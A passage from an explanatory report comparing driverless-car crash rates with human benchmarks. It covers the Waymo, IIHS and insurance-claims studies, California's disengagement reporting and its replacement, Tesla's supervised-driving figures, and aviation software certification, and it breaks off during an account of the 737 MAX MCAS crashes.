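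*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern at 56.7 million miles. Among its eleven crash types, the largest reduction was again in intersection crashes. The paper passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and Waymo's current comparison uses its methods. An earlier paper from the same group found 80% fewer injury crashes at 7.1 million miles. The fleet has now driven 38 times as far, in more cities and with newer software, and the reduction is 82%. The figure should have changed more if the early result had been due to chance or if expansion had made the cars much more dangerous.

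### The Insurance Institute's study

IIHS's study is the most useful check on these results because IIHS built its own human benchmark and did not use Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. It started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates because General Motors and Cruise, the driverless taxi company it owned, both reported the same crashes, and so did Waymo and the contractor that handles its test drivers. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.

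The researchers then excluded another 241 crashes. In some, a person was driving, and others happened off public roads. Some barely counted as crashes, such as when a car ran over small debris or the arm of a parking gate hit it. Two descriptions were too incomplete to judge.

The three authors read the company's description of each of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted both groups, for a total of 159 crashes, or 22% of the 736. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes, Cruise's in 50, Zoox's in ten and other companies' in ten. Waymo's car had no human driver in 64 of its 89 crashes.

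At the human rate of 4.06 per million miles, those cars would have had about 203 such crashes over the same distance. The observed count of 64 could easily have been somewhat higher or lower by chance, and an exact Poisson calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 49 to 82. Dividing by 203 puts Waymo's rate at 24% to 40% of the human rate, a reduction of 60% to 76%.

That interval accounts only for chance, and the bigger concern is the judgment about which crashes a reasonable person would report. Counting the maybes worked against Waymo. Only 25 of its 64 crashes were a clear yes, and counting those alone would have made its rate 88% lower than that of human drivers. But the authors may have dismissed some crashes too readily. The federal data mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes they marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of those they marked no. If the same percentages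 hold for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of their 372 crashes involved the police. Using that count instead of the authors' judgment would make Waymo's rate 59% lower than that of human drivers. The size of the advantage is debatable, but Waymo's rate is lower under each of these choices.

In the study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very uncertain because Waymo's cars had only two crashes there in about half a million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. The true rate in Austin could be anywhere from 87% lower than human drivers' to nearly four times as high.

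The San Francisco result needs a better explanation, because Waymo's cars had 25 crashes there in 16 million miles. Allowing for chance, their crash rate could be anywhere from 4% to 58% lower than that of human drivers. The human benchmark also has two problems. The study used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate, while Waymo's own benchmark gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. California's crash database is also missing many minor crashes, because some police agencies send the state only some or none of their reports of crashes that caused only damage. In the study's human data, 53% of crash involvements in San Francisco included an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes are missing.

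The second problem mostly doesn't affect injury crashes, because California requires police agencies to report them. In the study's data, Waymo had five injury crashes in San Francisco, 76% fewer than the roughly 20 expected of human drivers. The 35% figure is therefore probably too low, though five crashes are a small sample.

### Why 68%, 82% and 95% can all be right

For crashes with injuries, IIHS's figure is 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. IIHS's 68% also includes crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's 95% is for serious injuries or deaths.

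IIHS and Waymo reached similar results with quite different methods. IIHS counted 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.51 for people. Waymo's own figures are 0.67 and 3.77, both more than twice as high, but the ratio between them is nearly the same. Waymo counts every alleged injury, including cases that IIHS left out, such as a person who complained of pain but then left the scene. Its human benchmark is higher because it adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busier parts of each city.

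The reduction probably grows with severity because Waymo's cars mostly avoid intersection and single-vehicle crashes, which tend to happen at speed and so more often cause serious injuries. Many of the minor crashes that remain involve another driver bumping a stopped car. In the IIHS study, 28 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes happened while its car was stopped.

Waymo's crashes might also be milder because its cars spend more of their time on slow streets than people do, which would have little to do with good driving. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Nobody outside the company can settle the question, because neither Waymo's mileage nor the human mileage is broken down by speed limit. Waymo weights its benchmark by area, which should account for some of the effect, since slow streets cluster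 in city centers, but can't account for all of it.

### The insurance-claims study

Insurance claims offer evidence that does not depend on police reports. Researchers from Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against its driverless cars with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer claims for property damage and no claims for bodily injury.

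A second study extended this to 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an 88% reduction in property damage claims compared with drivers overall and 86% compared with drivers of recent cars. For bodily injury claims, the reductions were 92% and 90%.

A liability claim usually means that someone thinks the other side should pay, so these figures come closer than crash counts to measuring the harm a driver is responsible for. They also avoid guesswork about crashes not reported to the police, because insurers hear about many of them. It is hard to know whether people claim against a taxi company as often as against a private driver. If they are more willing to claim against a company with money, the comparison makes Waymo look less safe than it is.

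The study is not independent, however. Its lead author, Luigi Di Lillo, is from Swiss Re, but at least three of the six authors work for Waymo, which also published the study. Insurers' claims data are not generally public, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis as they could one based on federal crash reports.

### Objections to the record

Critics often start by pointing out that so much of this evidence comes from Waymo. Its staff wrote the benchmark papers and chose the corrections. IIHS avoided those, but it still relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that Waymo wrote. Two of the people who wrote the IIHS study also wrote the *RAVE checklist* with Waymo employees and Di Lillo.

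Companies that file false reports take a legal risk, and NHTSA can investigate them, but this does not always deter them. Cruise did not fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and had to accept a consent order from NHTSA.

The advantage that IIHS found would disappear only if Waymo's cars had driven fewer than 16 million miles instead of the 50 million the company reported, or if it had hidden about 139 police-reportable crashes. To erase the advantage in the injury figures through June 2026, Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold. Small errors or some favorable reporting could move the percentages by a few points, but fraud large enough to erase the gap would be hard to hide, because most of these crashes involve another driver, who may have called the police or an insurer.

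The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, but Waymo's advantage is large enough that they are unlikely to account for all of it. If sober, attentive drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64%. They would need less than a fifth of the average rate to match Waymo's cars. This strongly suggests that Waymo's cars also have fewer injury crashes than most careful drivers, although nobody has measured this directly.

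All of these crash rates include crashes that the driverless car did nothing to cause. IIHS judged Waymo's car to be the likely or possible main contributor in only ten of the 64. Counting only those ten would make Waymo look too safe by comparison, because the human rate also includes crashes that the drivers didn't cause. The crash descriptions also come from the companies, and nearly all have parts blacked out, so they are an unreliable basis for assigning blame.

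Skeptics have the opposite worry, that a driverless car could cause crashes that others get blamed for, for example by braking unexpectedly. If that happened often, other drivers should rear-end Waymo's cars more often than human-driven ones. IIHS found that they did so 40% less often, though with only 13 such crashes the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more. Waymo's larger record shows 48% fewer injury crashes of this type, which is further evidence against a frequent problem, though unexpected braking may still cause some crashes.

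Another advantage of driverless taxis, unrelated to how they drive, is that they often have nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with someone on board. If the empty cars' crashes had involved injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 81%. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag opens are down by 82%.

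Empty taxis also add traffic, and IIHS warns that this could cancel some of the benefit. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but this understates its case. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. The argument doesn't apply to passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, because their trips replace no human driving, so any crash on those trips is an additional one.

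The most serious gap in the record is harm that doesn't involve a crash. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge (2026) reported that such incidents rarely appear in the data Waymo must give the government.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so the collision behind its stopped car near the Golden Gate Bridge would not have counted even on a surface street. Waymo excludes these crashes because police databases don't record vehicles that weren't hit, and counting them only for its own cars would be unfair. But leaving them out is fair only if people and driverless cars cause such crashes about equally often. Nobody has counted them for either group, and a system that stops in the road when it can't handle a situation may well cause more of them than people do.

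The number of serious crashes is also so small that a few doubtful cases matter. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report says so, and lists it as unknown when it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%. That would still be a large improvement, but this uncertainty is a reason not to make much of the rise from 94% to 95% between Waymo's last two updates.

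Quartz (2026) reports analysts' complaint that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. This limits where we can apply the result, though it doesn't undermine the comparison with people in the same cities. Even in those cities, the record covers only one company. The data therefore can't support the general claim that driverless cars are safer than people.

### What outsiders would need to check every operator

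Researchers can study companies that don't publish mileage, but the results can't replace a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports with the mix for human drivers. If intersection crashes make up a much smaller share of the automated cars' crashes than of people's, the cars may be good at intersections. But the share would also be smaller if the cars had as many intersection crashes as people and far more of every other kind.

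California required Waymo and Cruise to report their mileage to the state, which shows that a regulator can collect it. Chen and Shladover (2024) used this mileage in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* to compare the two companies in San Francisco. Cruise's driverless cars had the higher crash rate, but the data covered only about a million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. Chen and Shladover also found data for a rough comparison with human Uber drivers, though Waymo says no public source supports that kind of comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

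At the federal level, Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its miles by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving. This would do more than any other change. They also ask NHTSA to fix the crash reports themselves:

- **One record per crash.** NHTSA would mark the most complete report on each crash, so that researchers don't have to hunt for duplicates by hand.
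- **Who was driving at the moment of impact.** The current rule covers any crash within 30 seconds of automated driving. It also doesn't separate remote workers who steer the car from those who only advise it.
- **Standard codes.** Reports would describe injuries and crash types with the same codes that police databases use, and would list specific damage, such as a dented panel or a broken headlight, in place of phrases like "minor damage."
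- **Limits on redaction.** Companies could no longer black out an entire description.

Some of these changes are urgent, because reading every report by hand won't work for much longer. Extending the period by six months, to June 2025, would have given the IIHS researchers nearly 50% more incidents. The 2025 change to the rule helps by removing many trivial crashes, but it did not add mileage to the form. It also removed the zip code of each crash, which NHTSA had to restore three months later.

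Two additions would address objections that the IIHS proposals do not. Reporting mileage by speed limit would show whether Waymo's crashes are milder because its cars stay on slow streets. Requiring companies to report blocked emergency vehicles and dangerous stops, even when there is no crash, would give regulators a first count of the harm that crash rates omit. Neither has a human benchmark yet, and there may never be one for blocked ambulances. Regulators could still compare companies and see whether each company's record improves as its fleet grows.

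## Disengagement reports and supervised driving

A crash rate means little until a company has driven millions of miles, and many companies that test automated cars have driven far fewer. Nuro, which plans a driverless taxi service with Uber, drove 157,561 test miles in California in the year to November 2025. Human drivers would have about 0.6 police-reportable crashes over that distance, so we could learn almost nothing even from a year without a crash. For years, journalists and campaigners judged such companies by how far their cars drove between disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the automated driving mode switches off during testing, either on its own or because the test driver takes over.

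### What California required

From 2014, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company testing automated cars on public roads to report its disengagements once a year. Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, a company had to count an event as a disengagement if its technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each disengagement, the company had to describe the cause in plain language, name the type of road and say who or what ended the automated driving. It also had to list the miles each car drove in automated mode each month.

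Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also points out. If a company had 30 disengagements on city streets, outsiders couldn't tell whether its cars had driven 10,000 miles on those streets or a million.

The reports also did not cover private roads, simulation, other states, supervised automation or any fleet operating under a deployment permit, as the California DMV explained when it announced the last annual reports in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

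### How the reports became a ranking

Anyone could score a company by dividing its miles by its disengagements, and people soon did. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) credited "hard-working redditors" with adding up that year's filings. Claims Journal (2020) published the next year's scores, The Robot Report covered those for 2020, and the campaign group Consumer Watchdog calculated the last set.

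| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Waymo 11,000 (up from 5,600) |
| 2019 | Waymo 13,219; Cruise 12,221; Zoox about 1,700; Apple about 118 |
| 2020 | Cruise 28,520 |
| 2025 | Zoox 60,682; Waymo 19,234; Nuro 646 |

Consumer Watchdog used the 2025 scores to attack Uber's plans, under the headline *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*. The DMV had always said that the reports were not meant for comparing companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the reports as a standard case of records that a regulator collects for oversight but outsiders mistake for a measure of relative safety.

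Companies also criticized the disengagement metric, even those that ranked near the top on it. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. But a year later Cruise advertised its figure of 28,520 miles per disengagement in a blog post.

By this measure, Zoox's score was more than three times Waymo's in the final year. Chance can't explain the gap. Zoox had 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, far above Waymo's 19,234. But the gap could still come from something other than safer software.

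### Why the score misleads

The rule did not tell companies how to decide which takeovers safety had "required". *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* concludes that the rule's definition was too imprecise for uniform reporting. The 4brad blog post *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* offers a guess that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were mostly trying to count only true safety events, while those below that figure might be counting more. A company could also replay a takeover in simulation and conclude that the car would have been fine.

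The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's text covers only failures and takeovers needed for safety. Two companies with identical cars could have filed very different numbers, depending on which version they followed.

The score also fell when test drivers were careful. Vogt said Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users or out of caution, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Taking over at the first doubt is a sensible way to test an unproven car on a public street. Chris Urmson, who ran the developer Aurora and earlier led Google's self-driving team, told Claims Journal that ranking companies by disengagements creates an "odd incentive", because test drivers may feel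 pressure not to intervene.

Testing on easier roads improved a company's disengagement rate, because drivers generally intervene less on highways and in thinly populated areas. In 2019, Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also tested in suburbs and on freeways. Vogt said the measure was pushing companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places.

These effects can make the safer company rank lower. In a hypothetical example, Company A's software is twice as safe as Company B's on both city and suburban roads. But A tests mostly in the city and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, while B tests mostly in the suburbs and reports only the takeovers that prevented a crash.

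| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban miles | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| City miles | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Crashes prevented in suburbs | 1 (1 per 100,000 miles) | 18 (2 per 100,000 miles) |
| Crashes prevented in city | 45 (5 per 100,000 miles) | 10 (10 per 100,000 miles) |
| Precautionary takeovers | 154 | 22 |
| Takeovers reported | 200 | 28 |
| Miles per disengagement | 5,000 | 35,700 |

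B scores seven times better than A even though its software is half as safe. If A also left out its precautionary takeovers, its score would rise to about 21,700, but it would still rank below B because of where it drives. A stricter definition of a disengagement would fix only part of the problem. For the ranking to be correct, both companies would also have to report their mileage by type of road.

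The same effects make a change in one company's score hard to interpret. Nuro's fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers could have caused the drop. The written descriptions should have helped settle such questions. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in automated vehicles, thought some of the industry's objections were valid but called others "disingenuous" because companies were not explaining their disengagements properly.

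We also can't convert disengagements into crashes. Waymo's 2025 rate was 52 disengagements per million test miles. Its driverless cars, which have nobody on board to take over, had 7.4 reported crashes of any severity per million miles from 2021 to 2024. Even if a test driver would have taken over before every such crash, about six in seven takeovers would not have prevented a crash. The comparison is rough because the miles come from different years and probably different roads.

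### California drops the measure

In April 2025, the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* proposed keeping disengagement reports and making them stricter. Companies would have had to report monthly, use standard categories, and count a takeover even if a simulation later showed it was unnecessary. Companies objected that most disengagements were routine and had little to do with safety. By December the DMV had agreed to drop the reports, as it explained in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. It adopted the final rules on April 28, 2026, saying that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

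The DMV was right about the ranking, but it made the change at the request of the companies it regulates, so the four replacements deserve a close look. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), criticized all four in a letter to the DMV before the rules became final.

The nearest equivalent to a disengagement is now a takeover caused by a system failure. A company must report each case in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. This excludes takeovers made out of courtesy or caution, but SFMTA called the new term "entirely subjective" and possibly worse than the old one. If a test driver grabs the wheel because the car has misjudged a cyclist's path, the software may have been working normally and made a bad decision. Under this definition, the company could say that nothing malfunctioned.

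Companies must also report immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. These reports begin to fill one of the biggest gaps in crash data. Each must state how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Before this requirement, the DMV learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

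The definition still misses some stops. SFMTA warned that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for advice from a remote worker and then drive on without counting as immobilized. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road. They eventually finished their trips, so the new count might miss many of those stops as well.

The third new measure, hard braking, applies only to test vehicles. A company must report an event if the car brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 meters per second (7 mph). The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* has a field for what the car was braking for, with "no recognized object" as an option, which should help identify cars that brake for nothing. SFMTA supports the measure as an early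 sign of crash risk, but points out that a hard stop can reflect either excellent driving or a failure to slow down in time. It mainly objects that the rule covers only roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. San Francisco has almost no such roads except freeways, so the rule exempts most of the streets where cars encounter pedestrians.

Finally, companies must report their testing miles every month and must also report their commercial miles. This is an improvement because the old reports left out commercial fleets. But SFMTA asked for separate totals for each county and large city, and the DMV declined. Without those totals, Company B would still look better than Company A, even if both reported every system failure honestly.

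The DMV gave companies 120 days after the rules took effect to start filing these reports, so there has been little time to see how well the new measures work.

### Why regulators still need an early measure

Crashes are rare and come too late to help decide whether to let a car drive without a test driver. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that a company must test a passenger car for 50,000 miles with a driver, and then another 50,000 without one, before it can apply for a commercial permit. The company must also prepare a safety case for the permit. A system that crashed three times as often as people would still have a better than even chance of driving 50,000 miles without a police-reportable crash.

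Takeovers are far more frequent than crashes. Nuro's engineers had 244 to investigate in one year, over a distance in which they might well have had no crashes to study. Some disengagements are also dangerous themselves. In October 2021 a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving system shutting down. Tiny rounding errors in its software had triggered the shutdown, according to a report that the California State Assembly quotes.

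Consumer Watchdog argued years ago that disengagement reports, together with crash reports, give the public "a window" into how far the technology has come. The case for giving the public this information is strong, as long as people use it to study why disengagements happen and to track one company's progress. The most useful figure would be the number of takeovers that prevented a crash, if every company counted them by the same rules and its results were compared with its own earlier results on the same roads. Vogt himself suggested that companies and regulators review large amounts of raw video to learn why disengagements happen.

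### How Tesla counts its miles per crash

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) never appeared in the California rankings, because the reports did not cover Level 2 systems. Tesla did hold a California testing permit, and for 2019 it reported one 12-mile drive around its Palo Alto headquarters with no disengagements.

Tesla instead publishes the average distance its cars drive between collisions while the system is on. That figure depends on which crashes and miles are counted. In its older safety reports on Autopilot, Tesla counted a crash if the system had been on within five seconds of the impact and an airbag or other restraint had deployed. A crash seven seconds after the driver took over therefore counted as manual driving, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule for automated driving systems uses a 30-second window. The airbag threshold also excludes some serious injuries, because a car can badly injure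 a pedestrian without its airbags deploying.

A comparison of crash rates has to use the same severity threshold for both sides. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* reproduces Tesla's figures, in which cars using the supervised system drive about 5.1 million miles per major collision and 1.5 million per minor one. Comparing the first figure with a human benchmark that included minor crashes would make Tesla look much too good. Tesla's benchmark for major collisions, 0.7 million miles, doesn't seem to have this problem. It is close to the rate for people in the cities where Waymo operates, who have a crash in which an airbag opens about every 620,000 miles.

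The 5.1 million figure also excludes highways, so Tesla isn't comparing easy highway miles with people's driving on all roads. But the figure covers driving worldwide, while the benchmark is American. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they use it in good weather on familiar roads and drive the harder parts themselves, the system drives the easier miles. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* adds that early users may be more attentive than most.

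The benchmark also includes many older cars without safety technology, so the paper suggests that manually driven Teslas, which have it, might be a fairer comparison. Even that comparison would not account for differences in who drives which miles.

### What the human supervisor hides

Adjusting the benchmark cannot separate the software's performance from the driver's. Suppose the software sometimes makes an error that would cause a major crash, and the driver catches most of these errors in time. If we ignore all other crashes, three very different systems could have the same record of one crash every 5 million miles.

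| Software makes a dangerous error every | Driver catches | Miles per crash with driver | Miles per crash without driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 miles | 99% | 5 million | 50,000 |
| 500,000 miles | 90% | 5 million | 500,000 |
| 2.5 million miles | 50% | 5 million | 2.5 million |

Against a human benchmark of one crash per 0.7 million miles, the software in the top row would crash 14 times as often as people if it drove alone, and the software in the bottom row less than a third as often. Tesla's published figure is consistent with both rows, and no amount of additional supervised driving would show which is right. To find out, we would need either to know how often drivers prevent crashes, which disengagement reports were supposed to measure, or to let the software drive alone.

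The combined safety record of the driver and the software can get worse even as the software improves. Suppose an update to the system in the top row halves its dangerous errors to one every 100,000 miles. Drivers notice that it rarely goes wrong, pay less attention and now catch 97% of errors instead of 99%. The car then crashes every 3.3 million miles instead of every 5 million.

Tesla's figures are still relevant to a buyer who intends to watch the road and wants to know how safe the driver and system are together, with allowances for road choice and vehicle age. They aren't evidence that the system would be safe without a driver watching.

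### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla started carrying taxi passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without an employee. Only those later rides can show how the system performs alone, because an employee on board could stop the car.

Evidence on the safety of Tesla's driverless cars is still very limited. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reviewed crash-rate studies in October 2026, and none of them gave a rate for Tesla, so there is no independent figure to compare with Waymo's.

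Tesla would need relatively few driverless miles for a first answer on whether its cars have fewer injury crashes than people. The human benchmark that Waymo uses for Austin is about 3.2 injury crashes per million miles. About 930,000 driverless miles on similar streets without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence that Tesla's cars have a lower rate. A single injury crash would raise the distance needed to about 1.5 million miles. Others could check the result only if Tesla published its driverless miles separately from those driven with an employee on board.

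## Approval by design review in aircraft and cars

Car regulators have to approve driverless cars before there are enough driverless miles to judge them by. Aviation regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. The failures they most want to prevent are too rare for any test program to measure how often they happen, so they approve a new airliner mainly by examining its design.

### One in a billion

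To satisfy the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a manufacturer lists the ways in which a plane's systems could fail and sorts these "failure conditions" by how much harm they would do. The worse the harm, the rarer the failure has to be. The limits below on how often each kind may occur come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how to comply with the rule on aircraft systems.

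| Category | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots, some discomfort for passengers | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the pilots, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious injuries or deaths | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | about 1 in 1 billion |

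The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the plane's systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that a plane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. They gave each an equal share of the limit, which came to one per billion flight hours.

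The limit of one in a billion flight hours therefore applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition. A plane with 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophe every 10 million hours on average. Even with a single condition at the limit, a fleet of 1,000 planes flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of experiencing it, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

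The assumption of 100 conditions was only a convenient guess. The FAA has kept the resulting figures because planes designed to meet them have proved acceptably safe, but it warns that meeting a figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### How analysis stands in for flight hours

Engineers estimate odds of one in a billion by combining the rates of failures that are common enough to measure. They use a failure modes and effects analysis to trace what each possible failure of a part, such as a sensor, would do to the plane. They also use a fault tree to work back from a disaster, such as the loss of all flight controls, to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

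Suppose a plane would crash only if two computers failed during the same one-hour flight, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion, a tenth of the one-in-a-billion limit. But if 1% of failures come from something that disables both computers, such as an overheated equipment bay, the plane would lose both about once in 10 million hours, or 100 times the limit.

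Redundancy adds little safety unless the backups are independent, so engineers separate them and give them different power supplies. If a manufacturer can't show that failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

A backup is also useless if it has failed without anyone noticing. One accepted safeguard keeps the chance of such a hidden failure below 1 in 1,000. If the backup fails once in 100,000 hours, the plane or its mechanics would have to check it at least every 100 hours.

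This arithmetic doesn't work well for software. A program doesn't wear out, and if it contains a mistake, every copy will make the same mistake when given the same inputs, so adding a second computer with the same program doesn't prevent the failure. Engineers also can't test every situation, because a complex system has too many possible states.

The FAA instead accepts "development assurance", a planned series of checks that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that the developers have found and fixed their errors. The checks are stricter when a failure could have worse consequences. Under DO-178, the main standard for aircraft software, the most critical programs must meet 71 objectives and the least critical ones it covers must meet 26. For the most critical programs, tests must show that each condition in every decision in the code can change that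 decision's outcome by itself.

These checks probably make serious errors much rarer, but nobody can say by how much, so they don't produce a failure rate. For this reason, the billion-hour requirement leaves out software faults.

### Why testing cannot verify such rates

Two papers from 1993 showed how far testing falls short. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. A laboratory testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. The reasoning is the same as in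 the Poisson calculation for cars, but the failure rate is far lower.

They also considered three possible shortcuts:

- Fix the faults as they appear and project the improvement forward. In one real experiment, a program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 after six fixes. If that trend continued, it would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years.
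- Test faster than real time. This helps with a system that makes one decision a day, but flight controls make ten or more a second and already use most of their computer's speed.
- Have three teams write the program separately, and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, a system running once a second would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

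Voting among versions, which sounds like the most promising method, is limited because people tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A long test cannot rule out rare joint failures either. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

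Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead us to believe. (Strigini is the same researcher who later defended RAND's mileage calculation.) For someone who starts with no opinion about a program, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours after *t₀* hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of completing a 10-hour flight but only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. It would need a billion hours without a failure to have a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

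A developer's good reputation isn't enough to show that its next program will be safe. If a company's last ten programs all met their safety target, and we knew nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet it is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%. That leaves an 8% chance that the program will miss its target, by an unknown amount. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong about the world. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all these kinds of evidence would justify more confidence, but still far too little.

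Some of this is now out of date. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt had shifted to whether the simulator was realistic and could detect a wrong answer. They were disappointed that, after 20 years, the industry still hadn't collected good evidence on how well its recommended practices worked.

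Littlewood and Strigini also objected to how people had used their argument. Some engineers concluded that since nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, it was right to certify software without trying to. Others wanted to drop probabilities altogether. Littlewood and Strigini thought that regulators should instead state how confident they are, and that putting a system into service with limited confidence should be an open political decision about acceptable risk.

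The gap is smaller for cars because human drivers set a much lower bar. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, one road death per 92 million miles is one every 3.7 million hours, and Waymo's cars have already driven about 11 million hours. A large fleet can therefore eventually drive enough to show whether it is safer than human drivers, but no single type of aircraft is likely to fly enough to confirm a rate of one in a billion per flight hour.

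### What the review of the 737 MAX missed

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that Boeing added because the plane's larger engines tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. When a sensor indicated too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. On both flights the left sensor gave false readings, about 20 degrees above the right one on the Lion Air plane and 59 degrees above it on the Ethiopian one. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS could act again five seconds later. In the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight, it pushed the nose down more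 than 20 times.

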